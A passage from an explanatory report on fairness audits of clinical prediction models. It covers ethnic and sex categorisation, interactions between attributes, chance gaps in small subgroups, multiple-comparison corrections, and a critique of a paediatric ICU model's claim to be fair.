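| Korean | Alcohol abuse | 3.5 |
| Puerto Rican | Accidental heroin poisoning | 12.3 |
| Russian | Hypertensive heart disease with heart failure | 9.1 |
| Cape Verdean | Post-term pregnancy | 3.6 |

These ratios are not adjusted for age or sex. A group with many young women will have more pregnancies, and a group with many old people will have more heart failure, so part of the apparent ethnic difference may be due to age. The models still performed differently across ethnic groups, but an auditor looking for the cause would need to separate the effects of age and ethnicity.

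Black patients who named a narrower ethnic group had fewer long-term illnesses than those who did not. Movva and colleagues suggest that those who named one include more immigrants, who in earlier studies were often healthier than people born in the United States.

Finally, the team tested whether the same symptom carries the same risk in every fine group. For each coarse group, they fitted two regressions. The first let the fine groups differ only in baseline risk, while the second also let the weight of each symptom or measurement vary between them. The second fitted significantly better in all four coarse groups, for both admissions and critical outcomes.

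Testing one feature at a time, the team found nine whose weights for predicting critical outcomes differed significantly among Asian patients, eight among Hispanic patients, seven among Black patients and two among White patients. One of these features was the urgency score from 1 to 5 that nurses assign on arrival, whose weight varied within three of the four coarse groups. If nurses scored everyone consistently by risk, a given score would indicate the same risk for all patients, so the scoring may suit some groups better than others.

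The cause affects which remedies can work. Adding a fixed amount to every Korean patient's score would change how many pass the decision threshold, and so change the group's FNR and FPR. It would not change the AUC among Korean patients, because their scores would stay in the same order. If a symptom means something different in one group, the model has to weigh it differently for that group.

### What the Boston study leaves open

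All the patients came from one emergency department in Boston. Cape Verdeans are a large community around Boston but not in most of the United States, and Mexican patients in Boston may differ from those in Texas. Movva and colleagues expect patterns to vary by hospital and region, so their results do not support general claims about how models perform for Korean or Brazilian patients. They also think a study of several hospitals might find larger differences than theirs did.

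Many patients gave only a broad category. Some may not identify with anything narrower, some may not have found their group on the form, and others may not have known that they could be more specific. The share who gave a narrower answer did not clearly vary with the year, type of insurance, means of arrival or what happened after the visit. This makes a serious distortion less likely, but 83% of visits by Black patients and 92% of visits by White patients are still in broad groups. The study probably understates the variation in both populations, because it cannot show any differences among those patients.

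Movva and colleagues also had to decide which coarse group each fine-grained group belonged to. Following census guidelines, they counted Brazilian and Portuguese patients as non-Hispanic White, a choice that some researchers dispute. If they had put Brazilians with Hispanic or Latino patients, the White group would have lost one of its clearest outliers. They respond that differences were so widespread that any way of merging the 26 groups would probably hide some of them.

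### White, non-white, "Other" and "Unknown"

Movva and colleagues compared fine groups with the four broad categories that American researchers commonly use. A white and non-white split is coarser still. In the Boston data, it would merge 20 of the 26 fine groups into one. Black patients would account for 63% of the visits in that group, Hispanic patients for 24% and Asian patients for 13%. The non-white error rate would therefore mostly reflect errors for Black patients, and the six groups counted as White would share a single rate.

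*Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky, 2022) reviewed 26 widely cited papers that proposed fairness algorithms. Only 16 of the algorithms could handle more than two groups, and only 7 of those papers reported results for more than one attribute. The papers were about machine learning in general, so these figures do not describe clinical audits, but auditors often borrow tools from this field.

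Who ends up in the "Other" category depends on the form's other options. The 2000 American census asked about race and Hispanic origin separately. According to research that Wang and colleagues cite, 97% of the people who chose "Other" as their race also said they were Hispanic. If a form listed "Hispanic or Latino" alongside "White" and "Black", many of those people would have their own box, and "Other" would contain different people. On either form, "Other" may also include people of mixed ancestry who had to choose one box.

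Wang and colleagues tested three ways to handle "Other" when training a model on census data. They kept it as a separate group, moved each person in it into the racial group of the most similar person in the data, or left the group out of training. Keeping it separate often gave the most accurate predictions of employment for people in the group. For income, no method was best with every algorithm. The researchers advise extreme caution about reassigning people by computer, since it can place them in a category they reject.

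"Unknown" is a category for missing data, not an ethnic group. It can include patients who declined to answer, patients who were not asked and patients who were too ill to reply, and a model may well perform differently for each. About 28,000 of the 418,000 Boston visits fell outside the 26 groups. In the readmission audit described earlier, "Other/Unknown" had the highest FNR, but that figure does not show which patients the model served worst.

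*Role and Use of Race in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models* (Were, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of patients with missing race data can vary widely between racial groups in the same dataset. An auditor who discards incomplete records may therefore lose a larger share of patients from some ethnic groups than from others. In American administrative databases, the recorded race or ethnicity is also more likely to be wrong for patients who are not White.

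### Fine labels for training and for auditing

Although coarse labels can hide differences, Wang and colleagues found that training models with the finest available labels does not always work. They tested an ordinary neural network and five methods designed to reduce unfairness. The models used 2018 census survey data from California to predict income and whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes.

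The researchers gave each algorithm data on the same people with three different sets of labels. The first had a single group for all Asian people and Pacific Islanders, the second separated the two, and the third had more than ten groups, such as Hmong, Cambodian and Asian Indian. White and Black people kept their own labels throughout. The researchers left out any fine-grained group with fewer than 300 people.

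Wang and colleagues always measured fairness across the finest Asian and Pacific Islander groups, even when the training labels were coarser. They calculated the model's average score in each group among people who had the outcome, then reported the largest difference between any two groups. This is close to a gap in sensitivity, but it uses scores instead of flags.

The most detailed labels did not always produce the smallest gap. For journeys to work, the smallest gap, 0.03, came from an algorithm trained with only two groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model with many small groups may overfit, learning accidental features of the few people in each group. Some groups may also be similar enough for the model to learn about them together.

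This does not support auditing with coarse labels, because the researchers needed more than ten groups in the evaluation to discover that two worked better in training. They advise choosing training labels by experiment but evaluating at the finest level possible, with error bars where groups are small and results for the larger group alongside. They used income and travel data, so a clinical developer would have to repeat the comparison on their own model.

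### When pooling hospitals hides an ethnic gap

Merging datasets can hide ethnic differences, much as merging groups can. *Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) audited the automatic tumour outlines in MAMA-MIA, which combines 1,506 MRI scans of women with breast cancer from four earlier cohorts. The patients were 74.9% Caucasian, 16.0% African-American, 5.7% Asian and 3.4% from other minority groups.

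The model outlines areas on scans rather than flagging patients, so the audit has no FNR. Parikh and colleagues compared each automatic outline with one drawn by expert radiologists, using the Dice score, which measures how much the two areas overlap and is 1 for a perfect match. They counted a scan as a success if its score was in the top quarter, then compared success rates between ethnic groups.

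Across all four cohorts, the gap was 3.0 percentage points, and Dice scores did not differ significantly between ethnic groups. Within one cohort, I-SPY2, the gap was 10.0 points. Pooling can shrink a gap when the differences between groups vary from place to place. If 30% of white patients and 20% of Asian patients have successful outlines at one hospital, and the figures are reversed at another hospital of the same size and ethnic mix, the pooled rate is 25% for both groups.

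Some of the 10.0-point increase may be due to chance. The whole collection has only about 86 Asian patients and 51 from other minority groups, a single cohort has fewer, and Parikh and colleagues give no confidence interval for the increase.

On a second measure, the distance between the edge of the automatic outline and the experts' edge, the pooled data did show a significant disadvantage for Asian patients. Adjusting for the cohort that each scan came from reduced this effect by 64%, so most of the apparent gap reflected where patients had their scans. The same adjustment reduced the effect on the Dice score by only 6%. Pooling can create an ethnic gap as well as hide one, so an auditor with data from several hospitals needs the results for each hospital.

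### The categories in American and English records

Auditors can use only the ethnic groups that someone recorded. In the United States, the usual starting point is the Office of Management and Budget's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15, which governs federal statistics. Much research on health inequality uses the same categories. The table lists the minimum categories in each version, from the Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) and the Office of Management and Budget's *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15*.

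| Version | Minimum categories | Hispanic origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1977 | American Indian or Alaskan Native; Asian or Pacific Islander; Black; White | Separate from race |
| 1997 | The same, except that Asian people are now separate from Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, which makes five | Separate from race |
| 2024 | The five from 1997, plus "Hispanic or Latino" and "Middle Eastern or North African", which makes seven | In the same question as race |

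The 2024 version also requires agencies to collect more detailed categories by default. This could eventually give auditors much better data, but progress has been slow. The Office of Management and Budget (2025) confirmed that the standard remained in effect but moved the compliance deadline from March to September 2029. In March 2026, the office gave agencies another year, until March 2027, to submit their plans.

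Some agencies may not adopt the standard. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) reports that agencies have begun to retreat from plans to adopt it, and that some federal surveys and forms are losing their questions on race and ethnicity. In September 2026, the Trump administration proposed removing race and ethnicity from the 2030 census, according to NPR's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). That census would be the first since 1790 without a question about race. In November, Federal News Network's *Researchers and census advocates are raising concerns about proposed changes* (2026) still described the changes as proposals.

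Census figures help check whether the patients in a dataset resemble the population the model will serve, but an audit can calculate a false negative rate without them. A change in federal categories could also spread to the forms hospitals use.

NHS hospitals in England have for years recorded ethnicity using the 16 categories of the 2001 census, plus a code for patients who do not state theirs. The categories include three White, four Mixed, four Asian and three Black groups, as well as Chinese and "any other ethnic group". An auditor in England can therefore often separate Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi patients without collecting new data.

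The same broad ethnic label can cover different groups in England and the United States. England's 2001 list puts Chinese people outside the Asian group, and the census moved them into it in 2011. An English audit that uses the 2001 list may report a false negative rate for "Asian" patients who are mostly of South Asian origin, while the "Asian" group in an American audit also includes Chinese, Korean and Japanese patients.

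QRISK3, a calculator that English GPs use to estimate the risk of heart attack and stroke, shows that finer categories can be practical in routine care. It has nine ethnic categories, including separate ones for Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi and Chinese patients. But it combines White patients with those whose ethnicity is not stated, so an audit using its categories could not show whether the calculator works less well when ethnicity is missing.

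### Are finer categories any more real?

One objection to narrower ethnic categories is that they are social inventions too. Were and colleagues stress that race has no biological basis and does not correspond to discrete genetic groups. The meaning of a category can change between countries and over time, and some people do not identify with any of the options. Movva and colleagues accept much of this, noting that several of their "granular race" groups are really countries of origin and that people may describe themselves differently at different times and in different settings. If so, replacing four categories with 26 may only give an auditor more unreliable labels.

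The objection applies at least as strongly to broad categories. Under the 1997 standard, an American with Lebanese parents counted as White, but under the 2024 standard the same person belongs to a separate category. Wang and colleagues trace the label "Asian or Pacific Islander" to the late 1960s, when activists inspired by the Black civil rights movement used it to unite groups that had little else in common. Their shared political cause is not a reason to expect one error rate to describe all these groups.

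Ethnic categories do not have to be biological to be useful in an audit, and the federal standard itself calls them "socio-political constructs". If a model misses more cases among patients registered as Cape Verdean, those patients face a higher risk whether the cause is language, income, earlier care or something else. A fine-grained category is useful to an auditor if the model performs differently for the people in it than for others, which the auditor can only find out by measuring.

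Unreliable labels weaken an audit. Suppose a model misses 10% of cases in one group and 30% in another group with the same number of cases, and a fifth of the patients in each have the other group's label. The measured rates are then 14% and 26%, so a 20-point gap appears to be 12 points. Random mislabelling makes groups seem more alike than they are, but if the sickest patients are the most likely to be mislabelled, the measured gap could be too small or too large. Mislabelling is probably more common with finer categories, since a clerk who guesses a patient's ethnicity is more likely to confuse Guatemalan with Honduran than Hispanic with Asian.

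Auditors can reduce these problems by keeping each patient's original answer and publishing the rule that turns answers into groups. Others can then repeat the audit if the categories change or they disagree about which group Brazilians belong in. Were and colleagues also recommend recording where race data came from, because a patient's own answer and an observer's guess differ in quality.

Another response is to measure the factors that ethnicity may stand in for. Were and colleagues describe a model for predicting death in hospital that performed better for Black patients when researchers added data such as income, education, language and location. They suggest asking whether such data could supplement or replace race in a model. The audit would still need ethnicity, because the researchers could only tell that the model had improved for Black patients by knowing which patients were Black.

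## What binary sex and one-attribute comparisons hide

An auditor who finds an age band or an ethnic category too broad can sometimes go back to the patients' records for more detail. This is often impossible for sex, because the records hold only "male" or "female" and any finer detail was lost when someone filled in the form. Many audits depend on that field. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, reviewed 73 studies of fairness in healthcare AI and found that sex was the most common attribute, used in 49 studies, compared with 47 for race or ethnicity and 26 for age.

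### One field, three meanings

An entry of "male" or "female" can stand for at least three different facts about a patient:

- Sex recorded at birth, which usually depends on how the baby's external anatomy looked.
- Gender identity, the person's own sense of being a woman, a man, both or neither.
- Current physiology, such as hormone levels, muscle mass and which organs the patient has.

For most people, sex recorded at birth, gender identity and physiology agree. A transgender man was recorded as female at birth and identifies as a man, and if he takes testosterone, his physiology may match neither standard category. Testosterone builds muscle, which raises blood levels of creatinine, a substance doctors use to estimate kidney function. *Effects of gender affirming hormone therapy with testosterone on renal function* explains that this can make his kidneys look worse than they are. Intersex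 people, whose bodies do not fit the usual definition of male or female, may have no accurate option on the form.

*Gender harmony*, a paper on standards for health records, separates administrative sex, gender identity and "sex for clinical use", the value a clinician needs for a medical purpose. Many record systems have a single field for all three, labelled "Birth Sex", "Administrative Gender" or just "Sex", for example. Staff often first fill it in for administrative or legal reasons, and clinical software later uses the entry as a medical fact.

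A column's name is not enough to tell whether it records sex or gender. Lu, Sattler and colleagues (2022), in *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, took patients' sex from a column called "gender_source_value" and had to consult the documentation to learn that it was meant to hold biological sex. Albert and Delano (2022), in *Sex Trouble*, call the failure to establish what such a column means "sex confusion". They describe two related mistakes: assuming that sex at birth is the relevant variable for most purposes, and switching between sex and gender when the data contain only one of them.

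The tools that clinicians use every day have the same problem. In *Sex and gender classification in clinical decision-support tools*, Deb, Lim and colleagues (2026) checked 821 tools on MDCalc, a popular website of medical calculators. Of the 84 that ask for sex or gender, none offers more than two answers. In 16, the question and the answers do not match, usually because the tool asks for gender and offers "male" and "female". Deb and colleagues did not test whether the mismatch changes any results, and many clinicians would enter the same value under either label. A more serious concern is that, of the 70 source studies that mentioned sex or gender, 55 took it from health records, where it could have had any of the three meanings.

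### The same patients under three codings

According to *Tailoring cardiovascular risk prediction to females* (2025), all cardiovascular risk calculators in clinical use are sex-specific, so a clinician has to choose one of two values for every patient. Gosiker, Lesko and colleagues (2020) measured the effect of this choice in *Cardiovascular disease risk among transgender women living with HIV*. They used the Pooled Cohort Equations to calculate the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke for 221 transgender women at American HIV clinics three times, changing only the entry for sex. The last column compares the share of transgender women whose risk was 7.5% or more to the share of cisgender women (women also recorded as female at birth) at the same clinics.

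| Basis for the entry | Value entered | Median predicted risk | Share at 7.5% or more, relative to cisgender women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex recorded at birth | male for all | 2.4% | 1.03 |
| Hormone use | female for the 43% with a history of hormone use, male for the rest | 1.9% | 0.75 |
| Current gender | female for all | 0.9% | 0.35 |

At a 7.5% decision threshold, the calculator would flag about three times as many of these women under the first coding as under the third, although their age, blood pressure and cholesterol are the same in every row.

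The study's data included too few confirmed heart attacks and strokes to show which coding is most accurate. The most accurate coding may also depend on the disease. *Transgender persons receiving gender-affirming hormone therapy* (2025) followed 2,714 transgender women in the Netherlands who had used hormones. Compared with men in the general population, they had half the rate of heart attacks, about the same rate of strokes and 1.8 times the rate of blood clots in the veins, after adjustment for income, education and employment. If those figures are right, entering "male" for a transgender woman who has used hormones would suit a stroke calculator better than a heart attack calculator.

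### Error rates that nobody seems to have published

No clinical risk model appears to have a published FNR or FPR for transgender, non-binary or intersex patients. *Changes in cardiometabolic risk factors in transmasculine individuals over 10 years* (2026) reports no known validation of any cardiovascular risk score in transgender people. Some validation studies deliberately exclude such patients. *External validation of a web- and artificial intelligence-based HIV/STI risk assessment tool* (2025) excluded transgender patients because the tool's development data contained too few of them. Gosiker and colleagues excluded 14 transgender men and one intersex person for a similar reason.

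The closest thing to a measured error rate for transgender people comes from *Biological sex classification with structural MRI data shows increased misclassification*, which tested a model that predicts a person's sex from a brain scan. The model classified as male 14 of 15 cisgender men but only 16 of 26 transgender women. An error here means that the prediction differed from the sex recorded at birth. The result gives reason to suspect that models trained on two sexes may behave differently for transgender patients, but it can't show whether any model misses more of their illnesses, because this one doesn't predict illness.

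An ordinary audit by sex would not reveal such a problem, because such a small group barely changes the FNR of everyone recorded as male or female. To measure the group's error rate separately, an auditor first has to identify these patients. *When algorithms infer gender* describes American medical centres that infer who is transgender from diagnosis codes, prescriptions, words in clinical notes and contradictory fields. *Validating a Case Definition for Transgender Adults Using Administrative Data* (2025) tested such rules. The best rule for transgender men required a female sex marker plus either two testosterone prescriptions or one gender-related diagnosis. It identified 78.2% of the known transgender men and had a specificity of 89.2%. The rule misses transgender men with neither a prescription nor a diagnosis, so an FNR based on its labels would mostly describe those in treatment.

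In *Electrocardiographic sex index*, Karabayir, Celik and colleagues (2025) developed a continuous measure of sex from recordings of the heart's electrical activity. An auditor could use a similar measure to see whether errors vary with physiology. It would not replace asking patients about their gender, which may affect how doctors treat them and how early they seek care.

Official rules influence how often staff ask patients about gender identity. Deb and colleagues note that federally funded health centres in the United States had to report patients' gender identity from 2016, and that a 2018 rule required certified record systems to be able to store it. But Gao, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *What is Fair?*, warn that staff often record gender identity without adequate training. In January 2025, Executive Order 14168 required federal agencies to offer only "male" and "female" on their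 forms and to stop asking about gender identity. The order did not cover private hospitals' forms. An auditor with ten years of American records may therefore have data collected under several sets of rules, and needs to know which ones applied to each entry.

### How two attributes can cancel out

An audit that checks sex and ethnicity separately, the parallel format described earlier, can miss a large difference even when the labels are accurate. The table shows results for an invented model tested on 400 patients with a condition, 100 in each combination of sex and ethnic group.

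| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 10% missed | 30% missed | 20% |
| Women | 30% missed | 10% missed | 20% |
| Both sexes | 20% | 20% | 20% |

An auditor finds a false negative rate of 20% for men, for women and for each of the two ethnic groups. But in group A the false negative rate is three times as high for women as for men, and in group B the ratio is reversed.

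The four totals of 20% don't show how large the problem is. Because every combination has the same number of cases, each total is the simple average of the FNRs for two combinations. If the FNR for men in group A is 20% minus *t*, it must be 20% plus *t* for women in group A and men in group B, and 20% minus *t* for women in group B. Any value of *t* from 0 to 20 points fits these totals. The FNR could be 20% in all four combinations, or the model could catch every case in two of them and miss 40% in the other two. Knowing the FNR for any one combination would be enough to work out the other three.

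Statisticians call this an interaction: the effect of one attribute depends on the other. The gaps would cancel exactly only by coincidence, but they can partly cancel without one. If group B included only 20 women with the condition instead of 100, and the four rates stayed the same, the FNR would be 20% for men and 27% for women. The audit would find a 7-point gap by sex and the same gap by ethnicity, although the gap between groups defined by both attributes is 20 points.

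Splitting groups can never narrow the gap in FNR, so a larger gap among combinations is not a finding by itself. It is better to compare the combined gap with the sum of the separate gaps for sex and ethnicity. With equal numbers of cases, the combined gap should equal that sum if sex and ethnicity each have their own effect and do not interact. A combined gap well above the sum suggests an interaction or chance.

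### A large interaction in glaucoma surgery

*FairLogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) presents a software toolkit for auditing combinations of attributes and reports a pattern much like the one in the invented example. Souligne and Subbian tested a model that predicts whether patients will need surgery within six months of a diagnosis of glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The data came from All of Us, an American research programme that deliberately recruits people whom medical studies have tended to leave out. The table converts the published sensitivities to FNRs. The last column also includes about 50 people who belonged to neither racial group.

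| | White | Black | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 55% | 28% | 44% |
| Women | 22% | 34% | 28% |
| Both sexes | 39% | 31% | |

The FNR gap is 8 points by race and 17 by gender, but 33 among the four combinations, which is more than the 25-point sum of the separate gaps. White women have the lowest FNR in the table, yet an auditor who looked only at race would conclude that the model serves White patients worse. The gender gap also changes direction by race, with the model missing more men among White patients and slightly more women among Black patients.

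Souligne and Subbian give no confidence intervals for these rates. The test data included 247 White men and 238 White women. If 18.7% of each group had surgery, as in the whole cohort, each had about 45 cases. The margin of error would then be roughly 14 points either way for the men and 12 for the women, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole 33-point difference. The 6-point difference between Black men and Black women could easily be due to chance.

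The toolkit also includes a counterfactual test. It shuffles the race and gender labels among the patients, 200 times in this case, and checks whether the real differences in error rates exceed the shuffled ones by more than a set tolerance. The test estimates error rates from a statistical model of the outcome instead of counting missed cases. The glaucoma model passed, which Souligne and Subbian take to mean that the disparities may come from other characteristics that vary with race and gender. They also warn that models tend to pass when race and gender are only weakly related to the outcome, as they were here. Passing does not change the error rates in the first table, where the model missed more than half of the White men who went on to have surgery.

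### Smaller gaps and overlapping intervals

In a follow-up, *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases*, Souligne and Subbian (2026) applied the toolkit to two more prediction tasks in All of Us. The tasks were to predict bleeding within 90 days of taking a common type of antidepressant and stroke within two years among people with atrial fibrillation.

The stroke model is a useful test because its developers had already tried to make it fair. They tuned it to reduce differences in AUC between groups and gave each group its own decision threshold. The gap in sensitivity was 1.8 points by race and 3.2 by gender, but 9.4 across combinations of the two, nearly twice the sum of the separate gaps. An auditor would expect this pattern if the correction had balanced each attribute separately but left an interaction between them, although the study did not test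 that explanation.

In both tasks, the estimated FNRs varied between race and gender groups, but their confidence intervals overlapped, and Souligne and Subbian conclude that the groups were not statistically distinct. The intervals are for the modelled error rates from the counterfactual test, so they do not directly show how uncertain the observed 9.4-point gap is.

Overlapping intervals are also weaker evidence of equality than they look. Suppose two groups have FNRs of 20% and 28%, each with a margin of error of 5 points. The intervals overlap between 23% and 25%, but the margin for the difference between two independent estimates is the square root of 5² + 5², or about 7 points, so a difference of 8 points is statistically significant. Small combined groups also tend to have very wide intervals, which are compatible with both no gap and a serious one. The follow-up study therefore gives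 no firm evidence that either model fails a particular combination of race and gender, or that both treat every combination alike.

### Hispanic men in an advance-care-planning audit

Advance care planning means discussing with seriously ill patients how they want to spend the end of their lives. Lu and colleagues audited two models that Stanford's hospitals were considering for choosing patients for these conversations. One, the End-of-Life Index, predicts death within a year and comes with the widely used Epic record system.

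Waiting a year to see who died would have delayed the audit, so the team asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if each patient died within a year. A "no" counted as having the condition. On the cancer wards, two oncologists answered for every patient in their care. The table shows how many patients with a "no" answer were flagged by the Epic model. "Hispanic" here means patients recorded as Hispanic or Latino with "Other" as their race.

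| Patients | Flagged | FNR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 28 of 105 | 73% |
| Hispanic | 2 of 22 | 91% |
| Hispanic women | 2 of 9 | 78% |
| Hispanic men | 0 of 13 | 100% |

The model performed similarly for men and women overall, so an audit by sex alone would have found nothing. An audit by ethnicity alone would have found most of the problem, since the false negative rate for Hispanic patients was 18 points above the overall rate. Combining the attributes added only that both flagged patients were women.

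That last step rests on only 22 Hispanic patients. If the model had picked two of them at random, both would have been women about 16% of the time. The published confidence interval for the men has zero width because the team calculated it by resampling the 13 results, which were all misses, so every sample gave an FNR of 100%. The exact method that Lu and colleagues recommend for future audits gives FNR intervals of 75% to 100% for the men and 40% to 97% for the women. Even these may be too narrow, because each record is a hospital stay and some patients appear more than once.

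The evidence for Hispanic patients as a whole is stronger. If ethnicity made no difference, the model would have had about a 3% chance of flagging two or fewer of them. But the audit compared many groups, and with enough comparisons one result like this becomes likely. The Epic model also flagged none of the three Hispanic men with a "no" in general hospital medicine or the one in primary care, which fits the same pattern but adds only four cases. The second model, built by Stanford, did not show the same weakness on the cancer wards.

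An FNR measured against clinicians' opinions can also mislead if the opinions are wrong. The Epic model's predictions implied 1.4 deaths among the 17 stays by Hispanic men, while the oncologists thought 13 might end in death within the year. Lu and colleagues think it more likely that the model's estimates were too low, because the oncologists answered "no" about equally often across ethnic groups. They acknowledge they cannot be sure without knowing who died.

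Another audit, described by Gao and colleagues, found the opposite pattern in chest X-ray models, which missed disease more often in several under-served groups, including Hispanic women. An auditor who had read just the Stanford study might have checked only Hispanic men. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations, and neither study gives a reliable way to predict which one a new model will serve worst.

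## What finer groups cost

Few hospitals have enough cases to fill 40 combinations of sex, ethnicity and age, and some audits could involve thousands. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) describe a European audit with three binary attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. That makes 2,592 groups without counting age, so an auditor with 400 cases would have none in most of them. Splitting cases into small groups also creates false differences by chance, which sometimes does more damage than hiding real differences by merging groups.

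### Counting cases instead of patients

The FNR is calculated only from patients who have the condition, so its precision depends on how many of them a group contains. A group of 500 patients in which 40% have the condition gives a more precise FNR than a group of 5,000 in which 1% have it, because the smaller group has 200 cases and the larger has 50.

With n cases, the usual 95% margin of error is:

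margin = 1.96 × √(FNR × (1 − FNR) ÷ n)

At a false negative rate of 20%, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way with 400 cases and 12 points with 40. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. If 5% of patients have the condition, getting 400 cases requires following 8,000 patients until their outcomes are known.

The formula is unreliable for very small groups. If a model misses 2 of 10 cases, the formula gives an interval from −5% to 45%, while an exact method gives 3% to 56%. If the model misses none of the 10, the formula gives a margin of zero, while the exact interval extends to 31%.

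False positive rates are usually much easier to estimate because most patients do not have the condition, including 7,600 of those 8,000. If all the patients are divided into ten equal groups, the margin of error is about 3 points for a false positive rate of 20%, compared with 12 points for a false negative rate of 20%. An auditor may have enough data to compare false positive rates across ten groups but false negative rates across only two or three.

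### Gaps produced by chance

Suppose a model misses 20% of cases in every group, and an auditor divides 400 cases equally. The true gap is zero, but the measured gap grows with the number of groups:

| Groups | Cases in each | Margin around each FNR | Average gap, highest to lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 200 | 6 points | 3 points |
| 4 | 100 | 8 points | 8 points |
| 10 | 40 | 12 points | 19 points |
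| 20 | 20 | 18 points | 33 points |

With ten groups, the highest FNR averages about 30% and the lowest about 11%. An auditor who ignored chance would report that the model misses cases nearly three times as often in one group as in another. Using more groups widens the gap by chance because each group's rate is based on fewer cases, which makes it noisier, and because the highest and lowest rates come from a larger set. Movva and colleagues resampled their coarse groups to check for this effect.

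*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) tested six summaries of differences between groups, including the gap, the ratio of highest to lowest, and the variance. In simulations, all six were too high on average. If people were spread evenly over 15 age groups and 40 language groups, an auditor would tend to find larger differences by language even if the true variation were the same.

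For the variance, the size of the error is known:

average measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance

In the ten-group example, each group's FNR has a sampling variance of 40 squared percentage points (20% × 80% ÷ 40 cases). The measured variance between groups is therefore 40 on average, although the true variance is zero. Subtracting the sampling variance corrects for this. If an audit measured a variance of 55, the corrected estimate would be 15, and the standard deviation between groups would fall from about 7 points to about 4. If the result is negative, the estimate is zero. Statisticians have used this correction since the 1950s, and it later became common in meta-analysis for estimating how much results really vary between studies.

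A bootstrap interval for the corrected variance needs a second correction. The original cases already contain chance variation, and resampling them adds more, so the excess in each new sample is about 80 instead of 40. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with no real differences between them, so the true variance was zero. In 1,000 trials, the ordinary bootstrap interval never included zero, even with the single correction. When they subtracted the chance variation from both sources, the interval included zero more than 99% of the time.

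They also applied the method to a model trained on the Adult income data. With uncorrected intervals, the true positive rate appeared to vary between age bands and between racial groups, but the corrected intervals included zero. The model may still have worked differently for some of these people, but the smallest of the eight age bands had only about 15 people in the test data, too few to tell. Lum and colleagues warn against dropping small groups, because this can exclude people who are already marginalised.

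This correction works for the variance but not for the gap. For a gap, an auditor can use the shuffling test described earlier for age cut-offs, but shuffle group labels instead of ages.

### Correcting for many comparisons

If the tests are independent, an auditor who tests ten groups at the usual 5% level has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, even if the model works equally well for everyone. With 40 groups, the chance is about 87%.

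The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% but also makes real problems harder to find. Suppose the FNR is 40% in a group with 40 cases and 20% among the other 360. A standard test has about a 79% chance of detecting this difference if it is the only test, but about 53% if it is one of ten.

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict than Bonferroni. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With ten tests, the smallest must be at most 0.005, the second at most 0.010, the third at most 0.015, and so on. The auditor finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold and counts it and every smaller one as significant. If the five smallest are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.019 and 0.030, and the rest are above 0.05, four results are significant under this method and one under Bonferroni. The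 tradeoff is that, on average, about 5% of the significant results may be false alarms.

Either correction can help a developer who hopes to find no gaps. Adding comparisons makes the significance threshold stricter for all of them, so a serious gap may no longer be statistically significant because the auditor also tested 39 other groups. Readers can still see such a gap if the audit publishes every group's rate and number of cases.

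### A 26-point gap in children's intensive care

P-WIN is a model that warns intensive care staff when a child is likely to deteriorate. In *P-WIN deployment*, Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran it for 90 days at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia without showing its alerts to staff. The 1,005 patients had 99 serious events, such as cardiac arrests and unplanned intubations. P-WIN gave at least an hour's warning of 73% of them, compared with 39% for the hospital's existing automated tool.

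| Patients | Sensitivity | 95% interval | FNR | P-value, compared with white patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 0.83 | 0.72–0.93 | 17% | |
| Black | 0.57 | 0.33–0.81 | 43% | 0.07 |
| Other races | 0.69 | 0.50–0.85 | 31% | 0.24 |

P-WIN missed events in Black patients two and a half times as often as in white patients. Because no difference between groups was statistically significant, Tweedy and colleagues wrote that the model "exhibited fairness across demographic subgroups".

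A p-value of 0.07 does not support that conclusion. It means that if the model were equally sensitive for Black and white patients, chance would produce a difference at least this large in about 7% of studies. Combining the two published intervals gives a gap of roughly 0 to 52 points, so the data are compatible with both no gap and a very large one. Even this range may be too narrow, because the 99 events came from 62 patients, and a model that misses one event in a child may be more likely to miss that child's next one.

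A short commentary, *There was no difference (p = 0.079)*, objects to the same reasoning in other medical papers and points out that a non-significant result indicates uncertainty, not equivalence. But it then mistakenly treats 7.9% as the probability that the observed difference is a false positive. A p-value cannot give that probability, because its calculation assumes there is no real difference.

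*Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains that a conventional significance test can provide evidence against no difference but never for it. One alternative is an equivalence test. The auditor decides how large a gap would matter, such as 10 percentage points, and concludes that two groups are alike only if the whole confidence interval for the gap lies between −10 and +10. P-WIN would fail this test by a wide margin. Even if a model's true FNR were 20% in both groups, an auditor would need about 270 cases in each group for an 80% chance of passing, so a deployment with 99 events could not have shown equality at this standard.

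Tweedy and colleagues acknowledge that the small number of events in some groups limits firm conclusions, and they call for more testing. This caution fits the evidence better than their claim of fairness does. They also left out groups with fewer than ten events, so the study has no sensitivity estimate for those patients.

An earlier study of the same model, *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU* (Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues, 2026), had more data, with 484 events from 2021 and 2022. It reported no significant disparities across demographic groups, although the AUC was significantly higher for newborns than for children aged 2 to 11. It compared AUCs, which can hide a gap in missed events. Calculating sensitivity by race for those 484 events would be a much better check on the 26-point gap.

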